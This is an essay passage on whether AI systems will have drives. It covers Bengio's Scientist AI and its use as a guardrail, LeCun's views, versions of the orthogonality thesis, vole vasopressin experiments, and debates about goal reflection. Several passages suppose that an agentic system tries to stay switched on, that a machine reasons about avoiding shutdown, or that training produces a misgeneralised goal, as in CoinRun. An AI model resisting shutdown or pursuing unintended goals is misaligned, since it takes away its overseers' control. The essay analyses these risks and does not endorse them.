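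A different objection, from *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, is that a system cannot learn what causes what from data alone, without making causal assumptions or taking actions, and that reinforcement learning is how AI systems get to act and learn new causes. This is correct as a general principle, but it applies less to the proposal than it seems to. The world model starts with assumptions about which causal theories are plausible, and scientific papers describe thousands of experiments in which people intervened. For new questions, the system could suggest experiments for people to run, though it would then learn more slowly than an agent that runs its own.

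The most serious problem is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could ask the Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, act on the answer, report what happened and ask again. The predictor would still have no drive, but the whole arrangement would pursue the goal and could try to stay switched on in order to achieve it. They propose technical safeguards, security and laws to prevent this.

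People also want agents, and in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio conceded that he could have explained better how a goal-free predictor helps when companies are building systems with goals. His short-term answer is to use it as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks any that are too likely to cause harm.

The acceptable risk per action depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the guardrail allows any action with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that takes 10,000 independent actions at that limit has a 63 percent chance of causing serious harm at least once. The guardrail would also need to detect harmful plans made of steps that each look innocent. Both tasks require good predictions but no drive, which makes the guardrail the most practical part of Bengio's proposal.

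### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

LeCun and Bengio disagreed about AI's motives in the 2019 debate, and their positions have since become more detailed but not much closer. By the time of *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika, LeCun had left Meta and become executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that February, he called human-level artificial general intelligence overhyped and said AI should amplify human intelligence, according to Panda's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

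In slides for a talk, LeCun (2024) asked for machines that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and Bengio and colleagues also describe the Scientist AI as safe by design. LeCun wants an agent that can act only to satisfy objectives its designers have fixed. Bengio does not think anyone yet knows how to fix those objectives correctly, so he wants to separate understanding from action.

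LeCun and Bengio's group disagree partly because they estimate the danger differently. LeCun argues in his slides that AI is nowhere near human level, and points out that a house cat can plan complex actions. If he is right, engineers have time to build weak agents, see which drives cause problems, and correct them. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution before running an experiment that could end in catastrophe, even when the probability is unknown.

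LeCun's timetable would give Byrnes and others more time to work out what belongs in the intrinsic cost, but it doesn't specify what that is. Correcting weak agents also provides limited evidence about strong ones, because a robot that cannot yet work out that closing the door will lower its distress cost will appear to have a good empathy drive.

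## Does the separation of drives from intelligence support the orthogonality thesis?

LeCun wants designers to write an AI's drives, and Bengio wants to build an AI that has none. Both plans assume that intelligence doesn't come with goals of its own. The orthogonality thesis generalizes that assumption. The separation of drives from learned intelligence in the brain looks like evidence for the thesis, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the thesis claims.

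### Three versions of the thesis

Bostrom argues that an agent at more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, his term for a terminal goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

He says that these combinations are possible "in principle", and a footnote adds that giving a superintelligent agent, one far more intelligent than people, some particular goal might still be hard in practice. But many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a stronger claim. It helps to separate three versions:

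| Version | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | An agent with more or less any mix of intelligence and terminal goal could exist | A reason why some mixes cannot exist |
| No pull | Becoming more intelligent does not in itself move an agent towards any particular goal | Agents that start with different goals and end up with similar ones as they get more intelligent |
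| Arbitrary goals | Training will in practice give AI systems goals unrelated to what people want | Training that reliably produces the intended goals, or something close to them |

Car colours illustrate why the versions of the orthogonality thesis differ. Any car could be any colour, and a faster engine doesn't make a car redder, but the colours on the road aren't random, because manufacturers and buyers choose them.

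*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the possibility claim and then drawing conclusions that need the stronger ones. In a poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the poll used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly mattered, but the results suggest that even people who know the thesis disagree about what it says.

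### Where the two sides part

Zador and LeCun wrote in Scientific American that an AI's intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", which is very close to the possibility claim. Bostrom argues for that claim in a similar way. He expects an intelligent alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved, but says an artificial mind need not care about any of them for their own sake.

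Zador and LeCun assume that an AI will have the goals people meant to give it. People who worry about AI doubt this, and add that even a harmless-sounding goal can give a machine a reason to protect itself. The separation of intelligence from goals doesn't settle either point. An intelligence that can serve any goal can also serve one that somebody specified badly, or one that training produced by accident.

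The separation of drives from intelligence also works against Zador and LeCun in a way that they don't discuss. If an intelligent system doesn't automatically want to dominate, it isn't automatically kind either. They present Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human as a response to the fact that intelligence can serve any goal. But a robot has such a law only if somebody builds it in correctly, which would be unnecessary if intelligence made robots kind.

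### Giving a vole a new attachment

Biologists can test the possibility claim on a small scale by changing one of an animal's drives and leaving the rest alone. The best-known attempt used voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while the closely related meadow voles live alone and mate with many partners. In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues tried to give male meadow voles the prairie vole's attachment to a mate.

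Prairie voles have many more V1a receptors than meadow voles in the ventral pallidum, a part of the reward system. These receptors let neurons respond to vasopressin, a hormone that also carries signals within the brain. The researchers used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into this area in adult meadow voles. This gave 11 males about three times as many receptors there as the comparison animals, a level similar to that of prairie voles. The comparison animals were 11 males that received an irrelevant bacterial gene and 9 males whose injections had missed the target.

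Each male spent 24 hours with a receptive female. For the next three hours he could move freely between three chambers. His partner was tethered in one, an unfamiliar female was in another, and the third was empty. The researchers timed how long he huddled with each female.

All 11 males with the extra receptors spent more time huddling with their partner than with the stranger, compared with 12 of the 20 others. If the receptors had made no difference, there would have been about a 1.6 percent chance that all 11 were among the 23 males that preferred their partner. The treated males did not huddle with strangers significantly more than the other males did, so they had not simply become more sociable.

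When the researchers gave the voles a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor before pairing them, the males no longer preferred their partners. The two species have similar numbers of this receptor in similar places. Lim and colleagues therefore suggest that pair bonding evolved when vasopressin receptors appeared within an existing reward circuit. A male with extra vasopressin receptors still had to learn which female was his partner, and the receptors apparently made her matter to him.

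The change was also fairly specific. Treated males approached pups sooner and stayed near them longer, but they did not retrieve, lick or groom them more than the other males did. That test had only six males per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Lim and colleagues may have changed more than a motive, because V1a receptors also affect memory for other animals. Mice without them have trouble telling individuals apart, and in another experiment, rats with extra receptors remembered other rats for longer. The researchers did not measure whether their treated voles learned or remembered better, so better memory for the partner may have been part of the effect.

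### What later vole research changed

Later research contradicts the idea, encouraged by this result, that a single gene makes a species faithful. *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding* reports that most of the genes it studied are active at different levels in prairie and meadow voles that have never mated, so the V1a gene cannot be the only difference between the species.

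The density of V1a receptors may not explain much of the difference between individual prairie voles. Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, found that males varied a great deal in how strongly they preferred their partners. This variation was not heritable and was at most weakly connected with V1a receptor density. However, *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review, describes experiments in which blocking V1a receptors before mating could prevent prairie voles from forming a preference. The receptors can therefore be necessary for the bond without explaining why some bonds are stronger than others.

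The evidence on oxytocin, a hormone closely related to vasopressin, has also become more complicated. Decades of research linked it to pair bonding, but in 2023 a team reported that prairie voles bred without working oxytocin receptors still formed partner preferences. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, points out that this depended on how long the pair had lived together. After six hours only ordinary voles preferred their partners, but after five days the voles without working receptors did too. About half of the pups born to mothers without working receptors died, while nearly all the pups of ordinary mothers survived.

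Froemke also warns that huddling in a three-chamber test captures only one or a few aspects of a social bond. That warning also applies to the work of Lim and colleagues, who gave meadow voles a preference for a familiar female, which is one part of how prairie voles live.

These findings rule out the simple view that each drive has one gene, as did the survival of newborn mice without most of their AgRP neurons. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a motive can change while most of an animal's abilities stay the same. Vogel and colleagues and Lim and colleagues can both be right, because the first group studied why ordinary prairie voles differ from one another and the second studied what happens when the number of receptors in a meadow vole triples.

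### Why animals cannot settle the question

The vole experiment moved an animal a short way along the goal axis of Bostrom's graph, from one common mammalian way of life towards another. It did not vary intelligence, so it can't show whether a more intelligent animal would tend towards different goals.

Comparisons between species are weaker evidence. In Byrnes's example, squirrels and people learn to want different things, but nobody changed one drive and held the rest constant. The two species also differ in brain size, body and surroundings, and any of these could explain part of the difference.

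Mammals also share a narrow range of goals, such as finding food, avoiding danger and mating. No mammal has an innate drive to count grains of sand, but natural selection would soon eliminate one that did, so the absence of such drives is weak evidence about which minds are possible.

This evidence comes only from animals at or below human intelligence, so it does not extend to superhuman intelligence. The main objections to the orthogonality thesis concern the ability to think about one's own goals and decide to change them, which voles presumably lack. Even if drives and intelligence are separable in every animal, they could still become linked in a mind that reflects on itself.

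### Some goals need intelligence

Bostrom accepts that some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or would not last. A vole cannot want to prove a theorem, because it has no concept of a theorem, and a very simple system may not have enough memory to represent a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid could exist, but it would not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself.

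These exceptions matter little to the dispute about AI, because most of them involve agents with little intelligence and complicated goals, whereas the worry is about a highly intelligent system with a crude goal. They do show that the possibility claim, that any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal, needs the qualifier "more or less".

### Would a superintelligent machine think better of its goal?

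Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people warn that a superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater. When they say that any intelligence can go with any goal, they mean *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal.

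A chess program only looks for good moves, whereas an adult playing a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that to become dangerous, a machine would also have to consider more than the moves, and realise for example that it can't win if somebody switches it off. They see no reason why a machine that could realise this would not also realise that some things matter more than winning.

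In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could consider whether some things matter more than winning, but would have no reason to conclude that they do. Its only standard for judging other goals is the goal it already has. If it wants paperclips and considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its goal.

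He gives an exception. Suppose a stronger AI can read the machine's goal and threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The machine should switch because doing so serves its original goal, while refusing would leave it with almost no paperclips.

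The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would all along have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim, rather than simply making paperclips. He admits that this answer is partly circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a fixed goal like making paperclips.

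His reply works well for an agent with one clear goal, but people aren't like that. Someone who gives up hunting after thinking about the suffering of deer is weighing sympathy against enjoyment, and already had both feelings. Reflection changed what the person does without intelligence supplying a new value. A system that learned from human writing may have a similar mixture of aims, so reflection could change its behaviour a great deal. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that intelligent agents can revise their goals. But the result depends on the concerns the agent already had, and an agent without sympathy would have nothing to weigh against its enjoyment of hunting.

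Müller and Cannon also grant that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. So much of the practical worry remains even if they are right about the two senses of "intelligence".

### What if some goals are objectively right?

Reflection might lead every intelligent mind to the same place if there are moral truths for it to discover. Häggström points out that this requires three things:

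- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- Any such agent that knows them must act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute all three claims. If each claim had a probability of one half and they were independent, the combination would have a probability of one eighth. They probably aren't independent, since people who accept one often find the others more plausible, so the calculation only illustrates why a conjunction is harder to defend than its parts.

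Bostrom replies that the thesis could hold even if all this were true of fully rational agents, because an agent might plan superbly but lack a faculty needed to grasp moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks he is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

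The reply succeeds because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, but this also makes the conclusion less informative. An agent that plans well without moral understanding may be possible, but that doesn't show whether the systems people build will be like it. Language models learn much about ethics from the same text from which they learn to plan, so someone who believes in moral truths that motivate those who understand them could reasonably expect the models to acquire moral understanding along with the ability to plan.

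A superintelligence that acted on moral truth might not be good for people, either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that if pleasure is all that matters, a moral superintelligence might turn nearly everything into matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, since human bodies would be an inefficient use of atoms.

### Values that shift without converging

In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor defended a middle position, *obliqueness*, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. She accepts that a wide range of values is possible, but rejects a stronger form of the thesis, which holds that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally natural.

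One of Taylor's arguments is that an agent states its goals in terms of the things it thinks exist, and learning changes that list. Suppose engineers build a robot to protect fish, and the robot initially classes whales as fish. When it learns more biology, it has to decide whether its goal still covers whales. The original goal doesn't settle this, so learning has forced a choice about values. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into new concepts.

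She also argues that behaviour alone can't always separate beliefs from values. Suppose two people each take an umbrella when their estimate of the chance of rain, multiplied by their dislike of getting wet, is above the same threshold. One puts the chance at 0.2 and has a dislike of 5, while the other puts it at 0.5 and has a dislike of 2. Both products are 1, so someone who only watched them leave the house couldn't tell that their beliefs and values differ.

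Experiments on animals partly answer this second argument, because researchers can manipulate the brain as well as observe behavior. Activating a mouse's AgRP neurons makes it eat without giving it new information about food, which is good evidence that the activation changes what the mouse wants without changing what it believes. A trained network may not separate the two so cleanly, because the same connections might store both.

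The point about changing concepts is harder to answer. An engineer could tell the robot to keep using the word "fish" as people did when it was built, but the robot would still have to work out what those people would have said about cases they never considered. Taylor's argument therefore seems to me the best one against the no-pull claim, though it offers little reassurance. The robot's new decision about whales might be better or worse for them, and the argument gives no reason to expect the robot to be kinder to people.

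Häggström, crediting the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes an AI's goals as following a path through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path could end almost anywhere, whereas if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, every path ends in the same place. There could also be a moderate number of endpoints. Designers would then have less freedom to choose an AI's final goal, and would have to start the AI at a point from which the path leads to an acceptable one.

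### Does thinking need a body that feels?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued that good reasoning depends on bodily feeling. Some of his patients had damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. One, whom he called Elliot, scored well on intelligence tests after surgery to remove a brain tumour, but he could no longer manage his time or choose sensibly, and he lost his job and savings. Damasio noticed that Elliot also showed little emotion, and proposed that bodily feelings mark some options as good and others as bad before a person reasons about them, and that without these marks the person has too many options to consider.

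If that is right, intelligence and motivation are not fully separate in people, since choosing intelligently requires a sense of what matters. But the patients' test scores are evidence against this, because the patients could still solve problems after losing the ability to care about the outcome. Other researchers have also questioned how much of the patients' difficulty comes from missing bodily signals.

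The argument is weakest for machines. A Go program that evaluates positions with a learned number, and has no body to feel anything, can play better than any person. The evidence from Damasio's patients suggests that an agent needs some way of ranking options to choose well, but not that the ranking must favour food, friendship or survival.

### How each claim fares

The possibility claim holds up best, mainly because of how planning works. A program that searches for the fastest route needs a destination, and the same search will find the way to a hospital or to a bank that somebody wants to rob. The brain adds modest support, because evolution built intelligent animals in which an inherited signal helps to set the goals of learning, and in the voles, changing the signal can change what the animal wants. This removes the objection that motives and intelligence can't be separated in anything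 real, but it is weak evidence about minds outside the small group that evolution has produced.

The claim that intelligence exerts no pull on goals is probably false if read strictly, because more intelligent agents find more instrumental goals and may have to reinterpret their terminal ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests other possible sources of pull. For example, a mind might be unable to model social life well without some real social feeling. Sociopaths are an obvious counterexample, but according to the post, no known person lacks social instincts entirely. Nobody knows how strong any of these effects would be in a machine. The brain's separate circuits for drives and intelligence don't settle the question, because they show only that evolution didn't need to combine the two.

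Neuroscience does not support the claim that trained systems will have arbitrary goals. Training doesn't pick goals at random, because developers choose the data and the scores, and they look at the results. Even the CoinRun agent's mistaken goal, to run towards where the coin had been during training, was far from random. Some people argue that an AI's goal will almost certainly be incompatible with human life because the vast majority of possible goals are, but this assumes that training picks goals at random.

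That is a reason to reject "arbitrary", but not to conclude that training will succeed, since the CoinRun agent still missed the coin. How often training produces goals that are close to the intended one but wrong depends on the training methods.

### Separable does not mean absent

On Bostrom's graph, every agent has a position on both axes, intelligence and final goals. The thesis describes how freely the two can vary, and it would be odd to read it as saying that an intelligent agent can have no final goals. Similarly, a musician can change a note's pitch without changing its loudness, but can't play a note with no pitch.

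The separability of drives from intelligence is therefore not enough to support Zador and LeCun's conclusion that an AI will have no drives. Whether a trained system has a drive-like disposition depends on what its training rewarded, what its training text contained and how its designers selected it.

The untreated meadow voles are another example. They lacked a reliable attachment to a partner, and Lim and colleagues could add that attachment with a virus, so it was separable from the voles' other abilities. But the untreated voles still had other motives, since they ate, mated and sometimes huddled with a stranger.
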